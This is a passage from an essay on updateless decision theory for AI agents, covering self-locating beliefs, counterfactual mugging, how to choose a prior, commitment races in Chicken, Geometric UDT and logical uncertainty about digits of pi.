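The choice between SSA and SIA can still matter. Suppose Omega runs the simulation however the coin lands, but uses the answer only on tails. There are three kinds of call: the real one on heads, the simulation on heads, and the simulation on tails. SIA assigns each a probability of one third, so a CDT agent pays if the prize is more than $100, which is also the updateless answer. SSA assigns them one quarter, one quarter and one half, so a CDT agent pays if the prize is more than $50. If the prize is $80, the agent using SSA pays and loses $10 on average.

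The argument needs only a small change for an imperfect predictor. Cooper and colleagues consider a Newcomb predictor that is right 75% of the time. It could achieve this by tossing a coin, simulating the agent on tails and deciding at random whether to fill the box on heads. The agent is then equally likely to be the real agent on heads, the real agent on tails or the simulation. Taking one box has a one-third chance of gaining $1 million and a two-thirds chance of losing $1,000, for an expected gain of about $332,667. The agent expects to make 1.5 choices per game, and multiplying the gain by 1.5 gives $499,000, the advantage of one-boxing under the prior.

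The argument can work even if simulations are rare. Suppose the predictor runs one simulation and uses the result to fill boxes for a thousand identical agents. Each should be only about 0.1% confident of being the simulation, but if it is, its choice determines what goes into all thousand boxes. An agent that cares about all thousand agents therefore expects to gain about $998,000 by taking one box.

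### Predictors that never run the agent

Some predictors might study the agent's past behaviour, or be similar agents that reason in a similar way, instead of running the agent. Cooper and colleagues allow for this by letting the probabilities of what happens elsewhere in the world be any function of the agent's policy. They then ask whether some set of self-locating beliefs would make the best policy ratifiable under CDT. They judge which policy is best by conditioning on the policy, as EDT would, so their standard includes the benefit of being predictable.

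One of their examples is a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 5 if only she defects, 2 if both defect and 0 if only Theodora defects. Theodora takes a drug that makes her forget, decides twice, and counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates at each awakening with probability

1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

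This formula is the same as if Theodora, who doesn't actually simulate anyone, sampled Dorothea's choice three times at each awakening, took the majority and followed it five times out of six. Dorothea can therefore reason as though there were six simulations of her and one real Dorothea, and assign a probability of 6/7 to being a simulation. Three policies are then ratifiable: always defecting, cooperating about 36% of the time and cooperating about 88% of the time. Cooperating 88% of the time is the best policy, worth about 2.19, and cooperating 36% of the time is the worst, worth about 1.68.

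How far this method extends depends on the function that links the other party's behaviour to the agent's policy:

| The function | What Cooper and colleagues prove |
|---|---|
| A polynomial in the probabilities of the agent's acts, with no negative coefficients | A fixed number of simulations reproduces it exactly, and the best policy is ratifiable |
| Continuous | Simulations can approximate it as closely as one likes, and some series of ratifiable policies approaches the best |
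| Differentiable | The best policy is ratifiable if the agent weights its self-locating beliefs suitably |
| Discontinuous | In at least one problem, no reasonable self-locating beliefs make the best policy ratifiable |

The condition in the first row excludes some simple predictors. Suppose a predictor acts with probability 4p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the agent says yes. It always acts if the agent tosses a fair coin, and never acts if the agent's answer is certain. No fixed number of samples of the agent's answer can reproduce this, because a coin-tossing agent might say no every time and would then look like an agent that always says no.

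For differentiable functions, Cooper and colleagues replace the simulations with weights. The agent weights each place it might be by how often that place comes up and by how strongly the behaviour there responds to a small change in its policy. In another version of the twins' problem, Theodora's behaviour involves a square root, so no fixed number of simulations can reproduce it. With suitable weights, Dorothea assigns probability 5/6 to being at one of Theodora's decisions, and she cooperates, as the best policy requires.

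### Where no belief is enough

Cooper and colleagues prove the last row with an example in which an agent must decide whether to drink a bottle of wine. Drinking it is worth 1 if it is clean and −100 if it is poisoned, and leaving it is worth 0. The day before, a demon poisoned the wine if it predicted a nonzero chance that the agent would drink. The best policy is never to drink.

Suppose an agent that follows CDT expects never to drink. It is then sure that the wine is clean, so if it is the real agent, it gains 1 by drinking. If it is part of the demon's prediction, its act can affect only whether the wine is poisoned, which doesn't matter if the real agent won't drink. The agent therefore prefers to drink as long as it gives some probability to being the real agent, so never drinking isn't ratifiable. The proof excludes only self-locating beliefs that ignore an exact copy that exists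 or that put the agent in situations that never occur. An agent could avoid drinking by believing that its wine is poisoned, but under the best policy that belief is always false.

Nobody could detect a one-in-a-billion chance of drinking by watching a person. But someone with a program's source code may be able to check whether it would ever drink, so this case is less far-fetched for a machine.

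The theorems also require copies to randomise independently, and Cooper and colleagues show why with another example. An agent may pay $1 for one of two boxes. A predictor has simulated the agent and put $3 in the box that the simulation didn't take, or in a random box if the simulation took neither. If the agent and its simulation toss separate coins, the best policy is to pick a box at random, which gains 50 cents on average, and CDT with SIA gives the same answer. If they share their random numbers, they always pick the same box and never find the money, so the best policy is to take neither. But an agent using CDT with SIA that expects to take neither thinks that each box has an even chance of holding $3 and is therefore worth $1.50, so it pays $1 for one.

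Copies of a program produce the same random numbers if they start from the same seed. This helped the policy search in the coin game, but a designer who relied on self-locating beliefs would need to give each copy its own source of randomness.

### Which description is basic?

Where the theorems hold, a defender of updating could say that the agent doesn't need to compare policies, because it can estimate where it is and what its act would cause, and the best policy is ratifiable. But the absent-minded driver can't calculate the probability that he is at the first exit until he knows p, which is his policy. He could guess a value and adjust it until it was ratifiable, but in the matching problem an agent that starts by expecting A will stop at A. To find out that B is better, it has to compare the two policies as wholes, which is the updateless calculation.

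The self-locating probabilities are also not uniquely determined. If Dorothea imagines that Theodora samples her choice four times at each awakening and ignores the last sample, her probability of being a simulation rises from 6/7 to 8/9, but the same three policies are still ratifiable. Cooper and colleagues point out that infinitely many sets of beliefs would work this way. Since Theodora doesn't actually run any simulations, no fact could make 6/7 a better answer than 8/9. Both are ways of keeping track of how much Dorothea's policy affects Theodora.

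When a machine actually runs the same program several times, however, SIA's probability for a call is the fraction of calls of that kind over many repetitions. Neal argues for one third in Sleeping Beauty without mentioning bets. Someone who accepts SIA for reasons like these, and CDT for other reasons, will follow the best policy in every additive game without assuming that the prior is the right standard. Behaviour in those games alone therefore doesn't show whether an agent is updateless or combines SIA with CDT.

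Good behaviour doesn't show that a belief is correct either. Conitzer adds a biased coin, with a 99% probability of heads, to the game with three awakenings. On heads, the payments are as before. On tails, Beauty gets $100 each time she presses Left. If she is sure that her other choices match each other, the correct probability leads her to press Right every time, for an average of $99. If she mistakenly thought tails was 99% likely, she would press Left every time and average $201. Conitzer attributes this better result to luck, not to a correct belief. He adds that even his result for additive games doesn't necessarily settle what Beauty should believe.

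CDT with SIA and EDT with SSA give different probabilities for tails but the same price for the ticket. Both reproduce the ex ante calculation, which needs no self-locating belief. The policy is therefore the better candidate for the basic description, at least for an agent whose goal concerns the world as a whole.

An engineer may still want the self-locating probabilities. A program that compares policies directly has to work out the consequences of each one in every situation, whereas measuring the slope requires only estimates of how often each situation arises and what one act would change there. UDT1.01 similarly considers only small changes to what the agent expects to do. The program could use CDT with SIA to find ratifiable policies from several starting points, then keep the one with the highest expected utility by its prior. In the matching problem, it would find A and B and keep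 B.

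## Which prior should an updateless AI keep?

A program that compares policies by its prior depends on that prior being good. An updating program does too at first, but evidence soon corrects its probabilities. Suppose a compressor is either a sound model, which fails one night in a thousand, or a bad one, which fails one night in ten. An updating program starts out 1% confident that the compressor is the bad model. Each failure multiplies the odds that the model is bad by 100, so after failures on two consecutive nights, the program is 99% sure. Had it started at 5%, it would have reached nearly the same probability.

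An updateless program makes the same choices here, because what it does after two failures has no effect in situations where those failures don't happen. A poor prior does lasting harm when the payoff in one situation depends on the agent's answer in another, because the agent keeps weighing worlds that its evidence has ruled out.

In Demski's Lizard World example, an agent's prior gives it an even chance of living on Earth or in a world of lizards, who richly reward any agent whose policy is to behave like an updating agent. The agent finds itself on Earth, where Omega asks for $100. Judged before the coin toss, the expected value of paying is $4,950 higher than that of refusing. But if the lizards' reward is more than $4,950, the agent refuses, even though it can see that it is on Earth. If the prior probability of Lizard World were one in a million, the reward would have to exceed about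 $5 billion for the agent to refuse.

The arithmetic is the same as for No-mega, who pays agents that would have refused Omega. Demski worries that a designer can't easily keep such worlds out of the prior, because an AI needs a broad prior to learn about unfamiliar surroundings, and a broad prior contains many strange worlds.

One reader objected that updating agents have this problem too. Such an agent might believe in a god who rewards people after death for never eating apples, and no observation made in life would refute that belief. Demski replied that an updateless agent has to take both the god and the lizards into account, whereas an updating agent can ignore the lizards once it sees that it is on Earth. Another reader suggested that lizards who reward a policy and lizards who punish it would cancel out. Demski granted that he had overstated the danger but doubted that everything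 would cancel.

### The same coin every week

Demski also describes a mugging that repeats. Omega tosses one fair coin, and the agent loses and pays $100. A week later Omega returns, says it is using the same toss, and asks for another $100. It will do this every week forever. If the agent had won the toss, Omega would have paid it $10,000 in every week in which the agent would have paid $100 after losing.

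Demski assumes that the agent can afford the payments, that each dollar is worth as much as the last, and that the agent discounts later weeks so that the totals stay finite. Under the prior, each week's deal is then worth $4,950 before discounting, and the discount reduces that week's payment and reward by the same proportion. So if paying once is right, paying every week forever is right too. Over fifty years without discounting, the agent would pay $260,000, whereas it would have received $26 million if the coin had landed the other way.

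By the hundredth week the agent has paid $10,000, and Demski expects many people to feel foolish by then, because the other world never came about. But one of his readers thought the deal was a good bet, and another pointed out that it is no different from a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. They are right about the arithmetic, because nothing happens in week 100 that the agent hadn't allowed for in week 1.

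Coming to suspect a swindle gives an updateless agent little reason to stop paying. If h is its prior probability that Omega is honest, and a swindler would ask for $100 however the coin landed and never pay out, then paying is worth 4,950h − 100(1 − h) a week, which is positive if h is above 2%. A hundred weeks without a payout aren't evidence of dishonesty either, since an honest Omega would also have paid nothing after this toss. Diminishing returns to money are a better reason to stop, because the payments hurt more as the agent gets poorer, but Demski assumes that returns don't diminish.

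The remaining doubt is about the prior itself. In the story, the prior is right because we stipulate that the coin was fair and that Omega would have paid. A real agent has only the beliefs it started with, with no guarantee that they are right, and each payment stakes more money on them.

Demski considers a requirement under which the agent would eventually stop paying. The agent follows UDT, but with a prior that it has updated on everything it observed up to some earlier date. That date moves forward without limit, though it may lag far behind the present. An agent that took a year to update its prior on the coin toss would pay $5,200 and then refuse to pay more. If the coin had landed the other way, it would have collected $520,000, which is 2% of what it could have had over fifty years. Demski doesn't claim that rationality demands this. He uses it to show that people usually apply UDT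 as if the agent had already learned what situation it is in, while UDT itself may prevent that learning.

### Where could the prior come from?

The obvious candidate is what the designers believe when they build the AI, since they have no reason to make it ignore what they already know. With a broader prior, the AI would give up money for gains in worlds the designers don't believe in, and with a better-informed one, it might pass up trades they would have endorsed.

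But nobody can write these beliefs down. Demski imagines that the designers have narrowed their own prior to two candidates, P1 and P2, and can't tell which is theirs, though a very capable AI could find out. If using P2 would be catastrophic when evaluated under P1, the designers will want the AI to find out which prior is theirs and discard the other, which means updating on at least that information.

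A universal prior over programs needs no input from the designers. It treats the world as the output of a program and gives a program of n bits a weight of 2^−n, so simpler worlds count for more. But a program's length depends on the machine it is written for. If a class of worlds needs 100 more bits on one machine than on another, its weight is lower by a factor of about 10^30. An updating agent can overcome this factor if it gets enough evidence, but an updateless agent keeps the factor in its expected utility calculation wherever its answer affects those worlds.

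Dai raised the same difficulty in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009). A prior held before any observation should express total ignorance, but anyone who inspected a universal prior could work out which machine its author chose. Appealing to evolution doesn't settle the question, because any useful beliefs encoded in our genes came from a process that must itself have had a starting point.

Dai goes through four accounts of what the weights on possible worlds could mean:

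- Only one world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one it is.
- All of them are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one the agent is in.
- Some worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how real each is.
- All of them are real, and the weights measure how much the agent cares about each.

The weights look arbitrary on every account. Dai leans towards the last, which treats them as measures of how much an agent cares about each world, because people are allowed to have arbitrary values. This account suits his default for UDT, a weighting over every mathematical structure. It also changes how the repeated mugging looks. An agent that cares equally about both results of the toss can keep paying without being mistaken about the facts, because its payments help a world it cares about.

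One of Dai's readers asked why, in that case, he shouldn't care only about worlds where everything goes well for him. Dai answered that people don't care in that way, for the same reason they don't rewrite their goals to count every outcome as infinitely good. This seems right about people, but an engineer has to put the weights into a machine. Dai admits that his reading adds another hard problem to those already grouped under "values", which may never be solved.

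### How much should the agent forget?

Wyeth, who would build agents on simpler assumptions and correct them where they fail, criticises existing versions of UDT over the choice of prior. He asks how far back an agent should go if it must honour every commitment it would have made earlier. Other agents may have reasoned about its code before anyone switched it on, so it would have to go back to before it existed. A prior from that time could contain no information about the universe except what pure reason can supply.

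He thinks a prior that captures nothing about reality is just a set of mistaken beliefs. He expects updating agents with reasonable priors to come to agree in practice, whereas an updateless agent may follow a stupid strategy forever. He objects even more strongly to versions of UDT that also ignore what the agent has calculated, and he says he wouldn't build a robot that way.

He sees the appeal for someone who believes that all mathematical structures exist, because an agent that chose from total ignorance might do best across all of them. But he sees no direct reason to believe that they all exist, and he suspects that people who believe this have mistaken a tool of reasoning for a feature of the world. He also expects that, in any particular universe, agents that care about every structure will lose out to agents that care only about that universe.

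His alternative is for an agent to use evidential decision theory to pick a policy, based on everything it knows now. It would make commitments about the future, but would not honour commitments that it only would have made in the past. He concedes that this shares some of UDT's problems, because an agent that can rewrite itself as soon as it is switched on will make its commitments while it still knows almost nothing. He hopes that working out why it should rewrite itself would take the agent long enough for it to learn some mathematics first.

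In reply, Dai defended only the motive for UDT. He argued that we can't rule out that every mathematical structure exists, or that we ought to care about all of them, so a decision theory has to give the possibility some weight. He added that the whole collection may be simpler than any one member, since a very short program can run every program in turn. It would also be hard to explain why our universe allows life if it were the only one.

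Wyeth answered that a short description of everything predicts what we see only if we add our own position in it, and that doing so adds back the length saved. He put the chance that we live in something like such a collection at about a third, expected that a superintelligence could settle the matter, and said the exchange had moved him slightly towards Dai's view.

A third is a lot of weight, so Dai has the stronger argument on whether to consider other worlds at all. But Wyeth's main complaint was that an agent might act on bad weights forever, and Dai doesn't explain in the reply how to choose good ones.

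### Two agents that commit too early

A mistaken prior is more dangerous when other agents are acting on their own priors. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto (2024) disputes a motto he had heard in discussions of conflict between AIs, that superintelligences will avoid such conflict by being updateless.

His example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or dare. *Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, analyses a version in which a driver gets 0 for daring when the other swerves, −1 for swerving when the other dares, and −10 in a crash. A driver who waits to see what the other does and then responds sensibly encourages the other to dare, and ends up with −1. A driver known to dare no matter what gets 0 against a sensible opponent, who will swerve.

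Suppose a driver thinks that the other driver has already committed to daring with probability q, and will otherwise predict her policy and respond to it. Always daring is worth −10q to her and responding sensibly is worth −1, so she should commit to daring if q is below 10%. If two updateless agents meet, each with a 5% prior that the other has committed, each expects −0.5 from committing and −1 from responding, so both commit, and they crash and get −10 each.

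Both agents calculated correctly, but each started with a wrong prior about the other and fixed its policy before anything could correct that prior. Soto argues that thinking longer before committing doesn't reliably help, because an agent may fear that further thought will reveal something that makes it yield. This gives both sides a motive to commit early, when their beliefs are least accurate. Researchers call this a commitment race.

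Agents can also fail to coordinate without any aggression. If two agents have to divide $100, and one is committed to taking at least $60 while the other is committed to an even split, they get nothing, even though each may have thought its own rule was fair.

In the discussion under *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never has to avoid information. For such an agent, learning means responding to new information as its past self would have wanted. If looking at the evidence and acting on it is the best policy according to its prior, the agent does that. It could benefit from ignorance only if someone punished it specifically for knowing something.

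Soto agreed with this description. His point was about whether an agent lets its actions depend on what it learns. The more they do, the better it can respond to other agents, but the more easily those agents can manipulate it. The agent has to decide in advance how much dependence to allow, using only its prior.

In Chicken, Yudkowsky's reply can fail when the prior is poor. The agent is free to adopt an updating policy, "swerve if the other driver dares", but it will do so only if its prior makes it likely enough that the other driver has committed. With a prior of 20% it adopts the policy, because always daring is then worth −2. With a prior of 5% it doesn't. It keeps going even when it sees the other car coming and knows that a crash is certain, because a policy of swerving here would have lost it more in the cases its prior made likely. The reply works well for the compressor, because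 learning which model one has gives nobody else an advantage.

Yudkowsky could still be right about very capable agents, which might find ways to coordinate that we haven't thought of. Soto doubts that greater intelligence is enough. A machine finds it easier to beat a human at Go as it improves, but not to beat a copy of itself, and he thinks bargaining with equally clever agents is more like playing the copy. He thinks it is less than 50% likely that most superintelligences will coordinate easily in this way. He is also unsure whether agents that commit firmly would outlast those that yield. Agents that commit firmly bet heavily on their early beliefs and may ruin themselves, while agents that always yield may lose what they have to those that don't.

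### Possibilities nobody had thought of

An agent may also fail to think of a possibility at all, which is worse than giving it too little weight. A person can play a board game for an hour before she discovers a rule that spoils her plan. Macé and colleagues call an agent closed-minded if it keeps its commitment after such a discovery. Such an agent is consistent, but it ignores things that matter, and sometimes its policy doesn't specify an action.

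Their open-minded agent instead asks what prior it should have started with, had it been aware of everything it is aware of now. It then follows the best policy by this prior, among those that fit what it has already done. The agent is filling a gap in its original prior and reasoning updatelessly from there. It isn't conditioning, because it doesn't count its observations as evidence for the new possibility.

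Suppose Alice plays Chicken against a predictor who moves first. She assumes that the predictor foresees her policy and responds sensibly, so she plans to dare whatever happens. The predictor then dares, and Alice thinks for the first time of a "crazy" type, who dares regardless of her policy. An updating Alice would swerve because she knows the predictor has dared, while a closed-minded Alice would dare as planned. An open-minded Alice asks what prior probability p she should have given to the crazy type. Under that prior, daring had an expected value of −10p and swerving −1, so she swerves if p is above 0.1 and otherwise dares, even though the predictor has already dared.

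A normal predictor can exploit this. If it foresees that Alice would swerve after thinking of the crazy type, it dares to make her think of that type. She then gets −1, though the same predictor would have given way to a closed-minded driver. Macé and colleagues show that no policy can always be both the best by the revised prior and safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer the first property. Their choice is reasonable because Alice swerves only when, by the revised prior, she expects to lose less from being exploited than from risking a crash.

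They leave open how an agent should set the revised prior. One proposal keeps the probabilities of the old possibilities in the same ratios, but it doesn't specify how much probability the new one should get. It can also go wrong, because thinking of a new possibility may affect how likely the old ones are relative to each other.

LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* uses its title term more broadly, for any approach that lets an agent change some of its probabilities without fully updating on its evidence. This covers Demski's proposal that the designers' AI should update on which prior they would endorse. Soto replied that no kind of update is safe in general, because another agent could punish an agent for changing its prior just as it could for looking at a coin. Demski is willing to assume that this doesn't happen, as long as the theory behaves tolerably when it does. For an agent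 that bargains with others, that would assume an answer to the question in dispute, which is whether they would punish it for updating.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

In *Geometric UDT*, Demski proposes an approach for an AI that must learn what its designers value. Suppose they value either rainbows or puppies, with even odds, and the AI will find out which soon after they switch it on. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Anything else is worth nothing.

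An updateless AI has no difficulty with this. By its prior, always making rainbows is worth 50 and always making puppies is worth 45. The best policy is to learn which one the designers value and make that, which is worth 95.

The result changes if the values reach across worlds. Someone who loves puppies might also want there to be puppies in the world where people love rainbows. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbours", a name he credits to Diffractor. If both hypotheses care equally about both worlds, the figures become:

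| Policy | Worth if rainbows are right | Worth if puppies are right | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Make what the designers value | 100 | 90 | 95 |

An updateless AI now makes rainbows whatever it learns. If the designers love puppies, it knows this and gives them none.

Demski's remedy is to treat the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. If they can't agree, the AI falls back on the policy an updating agent would follow, which here is to make what the designers value. It then looks for the policy f that maximises the product of the gains over that fallback policy g:

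Π [E(U | f, H) − E(U | g, H)],

where the product runs over the hypotheses H and no hypothesis may lose. In the example, neither side can gain unless the other loses, so the AI keeps to the fallback. Puppy-lovers get their puppies, at a cost of 5 in expected value.

Changing the numbers shows that the AI is still updateless. If each product were twice as valuable when made in the other hypothesis's world, the AI would make puppies for rainbow-lovers and rainbows for puppy-lovers, and both hypotheses would score twice as much as under the fallback.

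A policy that can't be improved in this way is also optimal under some prior. In the original example, every policy in the table does equally well under a prior of 9/19 for rainbows, so that prior allows the fallback. Demski calls a prior that emerges from the bargaining "fair" and the one that expresses the AI's actual uncertainty "honest".

A reader objected that if the designers don't care which world they are in under either hypothesis, the AI should just make rainbows, because they are easier to make. Demski agrees, provided that even odds fully describe what the designers want. But if they have definite values that they can't yet articulate, he would rather have a guarantee that the AI serves those values than the highest average over guesses. That guarantee seems worth giving up 5 points if the designers might turn out to love puppies.

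The method can't rank the permissible policies if two hypotheses assign exactly opposite values to outcomes. Neither can gain without the other losing, so the product is zero for every permissible policy. The AI then has no reason to choose a policy over the fallback, even if it is better under all the other hypotheses. In a very broad set, every hypothesis may have such an opposite. Demski suggests letting a large enough coalition of hypotheses decide, but he hasn't worked out how to choose the coalition.

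### Caring only about the actual world

Demski's agent that wants money only in the actual world treats uncertainty about the toss as uncertainty about its own values, so the same method can apply. The designer divides the possible worlds into groups, which then bargain with each other. The agent follows ordinary UDT if there is only one group, and it can behave like an updating agent if the groups are very fine.

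If the two results of Omega's toss are in separate groups, the fallback is to refuse to pay. The group that would have to pay can only lose by paying, so the agent refuses from the first week. The agent does pay in the symmetric mugging, where both groups gain $9,900.

An earlier sketch of Demski's gives an answer in between. The agent has $500 and Omega will visit five times. The agent maximises the product of its final balances under the two results, as though failure to agree would leave each side with nothing. Paying on every visit reduces one balance to zero, so the product is zero. Paying twice gives $300 × $20,500, or 6.15 million, slightly more than paying three times. But an agent with an ordinary fifty-fifty prior would also pay twice if its utility were the logarithm of its money. The sketch therefore has the same effect as reintroducing diminishing returns to money, and doesn't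 by itself show that the prior should change.

The proposals differ in what happens to the plan the agent would have made before the toss:

| Agent | When Omega keeps returning | What happens to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| UDT with a fixed prior | It pays every week | It keeps the plan |
| UDT with a prior that updates after a delay | It pays for a time, then stops | It abandons a plan that it once judged best |
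| Open-minded agent | It pays until it thinks of something that would have changed the plan | It abandons the plan only after such a discovery |
| Geometric UDT with the results in separate groups | It never pays | It keeps a plan that its honest prior rates $4,950 a week worse than paying |

An agent can avoid breaking its plans by planning only what it will later be willing to do. In the discussion under *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Dai proposes a stricter test, which is whether the agent would keep its decision theory if it could choose another. The agent with the delay fails, because before the toss it would rewrite itself to keep paying. An open-minded agent may also fail. Macé and colleagues say it might want to become closed-minded if it feared acquiring beliefs it doesn't now endorse, or if being closed-minded would make it easier for others to predict.

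Even with a fixed prior, an agent using UDT would choose to remain updateless only under some assumptions. In 2024 Demski knew of no theorem showing that it would, but in 2025 he and colleagues sketched basic results of this kind for several versions of UDT. One of his readers had argued that the general claim is probably false when an agent treats its choices as evidence. For example, a person who programs an AI to take some action makes a choice that resembles other people's choices. If the AI instead decides for itself a thousand years later, its choice may resemble those of other superintelligences. The programmer could then prefer to settle the matter now, even if both would use the same prior. Demski thinks a theorem can reasonably assume that the two choices are linked to the same things, while the reader wouldn't rely on that assumption in practice.

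## Should an AI also set aside what it has calculated?

The priors discussed so far concern things an agent might observe, such as an alarm, a coin or another driver. An agent also learns by calculating. For example, it can work out whether a distant digit of pi is even without observing anything. Until it does, it has logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a fact that calculation could settle. Wyeth objected most strongly to versions of UDT that ignore the results of such calculations. But the argument for paying Omega after seeing the coin seems to apply to those results too.

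In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov replaces the coin with a digit of pi. Omega says it has found out that the 10,000th decimal digit is 8 and, because 8 is even, asks the agent for $100. Had the digit been odd, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on an even digit. To an agent that hasn't calculated the digit, odd and even are equally likely, so a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, as it did with the coin. But once the agent has calculated the digit, it knows that the world in which it would have won the $10,000 contradicts arithmetic.

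### What does Omega run?

Nesov wrote the post in reply to Dai, who had argued in a September 2009 discussion that an agent loses nothing by acting on its own calculations. Suppose an agent expects a visit from Omega and can't yet calculate the digit, but will be able to later. It can plan to do so and pay only if the digit is odd. If the digit is even, Omega asks for $100 and the agent refuses. If the digit is odd, Omega simulates the agent, the simulated agent calculates that the digit is odd and pays, and Omega hands over the $10,000.

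Nesov replied that Omega asks what the agent would do if the digit were even, not what it will actually do. He imagined Omega editing the agent's code, which includes a procedure that works out whether the digit is odd. For the 10,001st digit, which is 5, the procedure returns "true". Omega replaces that result with "false" and runs the rest of the program. An agent with Dai's plan then refuses to pay, so it doesn't get the prize.

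Each of them is right about the Omega he has in mind. With even odds on the digit, the expected gains are:

| What Omega runs if the digit is odd | Always pay | Never pay | Pay only if one's own calculation gives "odd" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's code, unchanged | $4,950 | $0 | $5,000 |
| The same code, with a false message that the digit is even | $4,950 | $0 | $5,000 |
| The same code, with the result of the calculation changed to "even" | $4,950 | $0 | $0 |

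The second row comes from a reply to Nesov's post. According to the reply, there is a definite answer to what an agent would do if told that the digit was even, because Omega can run the agent's code on that message. But an agent that checks the message will find that it is false, and can then conclude that it is in a simulation and pay only there. Setting aside the calculation helps the agent only in the third row.

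Dai later suggested that an agent could pay in the third case without imagining that arithmetic might have been different. If its calculation returns "even", either the digit is even or Omega has changed the code. The agent can't tell which, so it should act as though it doesn't know the digit. This resembles Demski's subjective-state calibration, under which an agent may be told only that the coin appears to have landed heads.

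The surgery may not have a definite result. One reader asked what Omega would do if the question were about the number 0 instead of a digit of pi. It is easy to imagine changing the output of one procedure, but much harder to imagine a program in which 0 is odd and everything else still works. Another reader asked what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. Someone who multiplies digit by digit might answer 38, but a machine that multiplies in binary may have no separate step for 3 × 3. In 2015, Soares and Fallenstein wrote that nobody had a fully satisfactory formal account of such suppositions. Without one, the result depends on how Omega's programmer wrote the surgery, and an agent that knew Omega's code would want to rewrite its own code to suit it.

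Nesov also describes a version that avoids the difficulty. Suppose Omega picks the 10,000th or the 10,001st digit at random. If Omega picks the 10,001st, which is odd, it runs the agent on the question about the 10,000th. The agent calculates correctly that this digit is even, and Omega sees whether the agent pays. A policy of paying is again worth $4,950, and "pay only if the digit is odd" is worth nothing. Here the agent can use everything it knows about arithmetic and only has to avoid updating on which question Omega asked, which is an ordinary observation.

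### The case for a fixed logical prior

Suppose the AI can't work out the digit but can write a program P to play against Omega in its place, and P will have all the computing power it needs. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues that the AI only has to choose whether P should pay if asked. Making P pay is equivalent to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that is willing to bet on digits of pi should accept, so it should write a P that still pays after proving that the digit is even. If the AI would itself refuse to pay after such a proof, it wants a successor that behaves differently from itself. To avoid this inconsistency, it would have to keep its original probabilities for mathematical statements and continue to use them to make choices.

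The argument depends on Omega being of the third kind. Against either of the other kinds, the AI could do better by giving Dai's plan to P, because that plan is worth $50 more than always paying.

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares and Fallenstein worked. It proposes that an agent should refuse to calculate certain things and instead use a "logical prior" inherited from its creators, who lacked the computing power to calculate them. But the agent should calculate the digit if someone offers it a straightforward bet on it. For example, it might be free to accept or decline a bet that wins $100 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. Under the fifty-fifty prior, calculating first and accepting only if the digit is odd is worth $50, while accepting without calculating is worth nothing.

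An agent could do the calculation and still get both benefits. Its policy could be to use the result for the bet but ignore it when Omega asks for money, just as an updateless agent can see that the coin landed heads and still pay.

It is less clear how obvious a fact can be before the agent should stop paying. A reader of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* suggested that a mathematical coin works only if it is harder to settle than simple facts about the agent. If Omega's prize depended on whether 1 differs from itself, even a CDT agent planning in advance would see that it could never win, so it wouldn't commit to paying.

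Another reader proposed that Omega compare the lengths of proofs. If the digit is odd, supposing that it is even implies both that the agent pays and that it refuses. Omega would accept whichever conclusion had the much shorter proof. One objection is that some digits might have very short proofs. An agent might then be unable to arrange for an even shorter proof that it would pay, and would miss the prize because of a fact about pi that it couldn't change.

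### A prior that hasn't done the arithmetic

Even if paying is right, it is hard to specify a prior that would lead an agent to pay. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that a probability distribution must give every logical truth a probability of 1. The axioms of arithmetic imply that the 10,000th digit of pi is 8, so an agent that is certain of the axioms must also be certain of the digit. This requirement also causes trouble for Dai's mathematical intuition.

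An updateless agent whose prior meets this condition refuses to pay, because under that prior paying is certain to lose $100. It would refuse even if nobody had ever calculated the digit. A designer who wants the agent to pay must give it probabilities that break the usual rules and decide where they break them.

The agent also can't set aside everything it has calculated, because comparing policies is itself a calculation. Even the cold-store program has to multiply and add to find its cheapest policy. In the mugging, the agent has to understand Omega's offer well enough to see that paying is worth $4,950, while ignoring the value of the digit. So it has to use some of its results and not others.

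*Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017) explains why setting aside a calculation is harder than setting aside the result of a coin flip. In the usual models, the agent knows all of mathematics from the start and learns only from observation, so it can write a complete policy that its later selves can follow without thinking. But if the agent also learns mathematics, its later selves are more capable than the one that made the plan. The early agent can't list every fact they might discover, so it has to hand control to a complicated program that it doesn't fully understand. The post compares this to people trying to direct an AI more powerful than they are.

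Calculating for longer can also make an agent's choice worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take $5 or $10. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. With enough time to search, it always takes the $5.

If the agent could prove the statement "if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get nothing", it would take the $5. The first half would then be true, and so would the second, because an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So the statement is true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem, showing this is enough to prove the statement itself. The agent eventually finds the proof and takes the $5. An agent that accepts the first proof of any kind takes the $10 in this simple case, but it can still go wrong when the consequences of its acts are harder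 to work out.

### Probabilities that come from calculation

One source of probabilities for unproved statements is a logical inductor, which Diffractor hoped to use in UDT1.01. It works like a market in which simple programs trade shares in mathematical statements. A share pays one dollar if its statement is proved, and its price serves as the statement's probability. The traders start with a limited amount of money, so none can keep profiting from an exploitable error in the prices forever, and the prices improve as the market runs. If the distant digits of pi are hard to predict, the inductor comes to assign a probability of about 10% to each possible value of a digit before anyone calculates it.

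A designer could stop the market early and use its prices as the agent's prior. At that stage, "the digit is odd" would have a price of about one half, and paying Omega would look worthwhile. The agent could keep calculating afterwards but use the results only as its policy allows.

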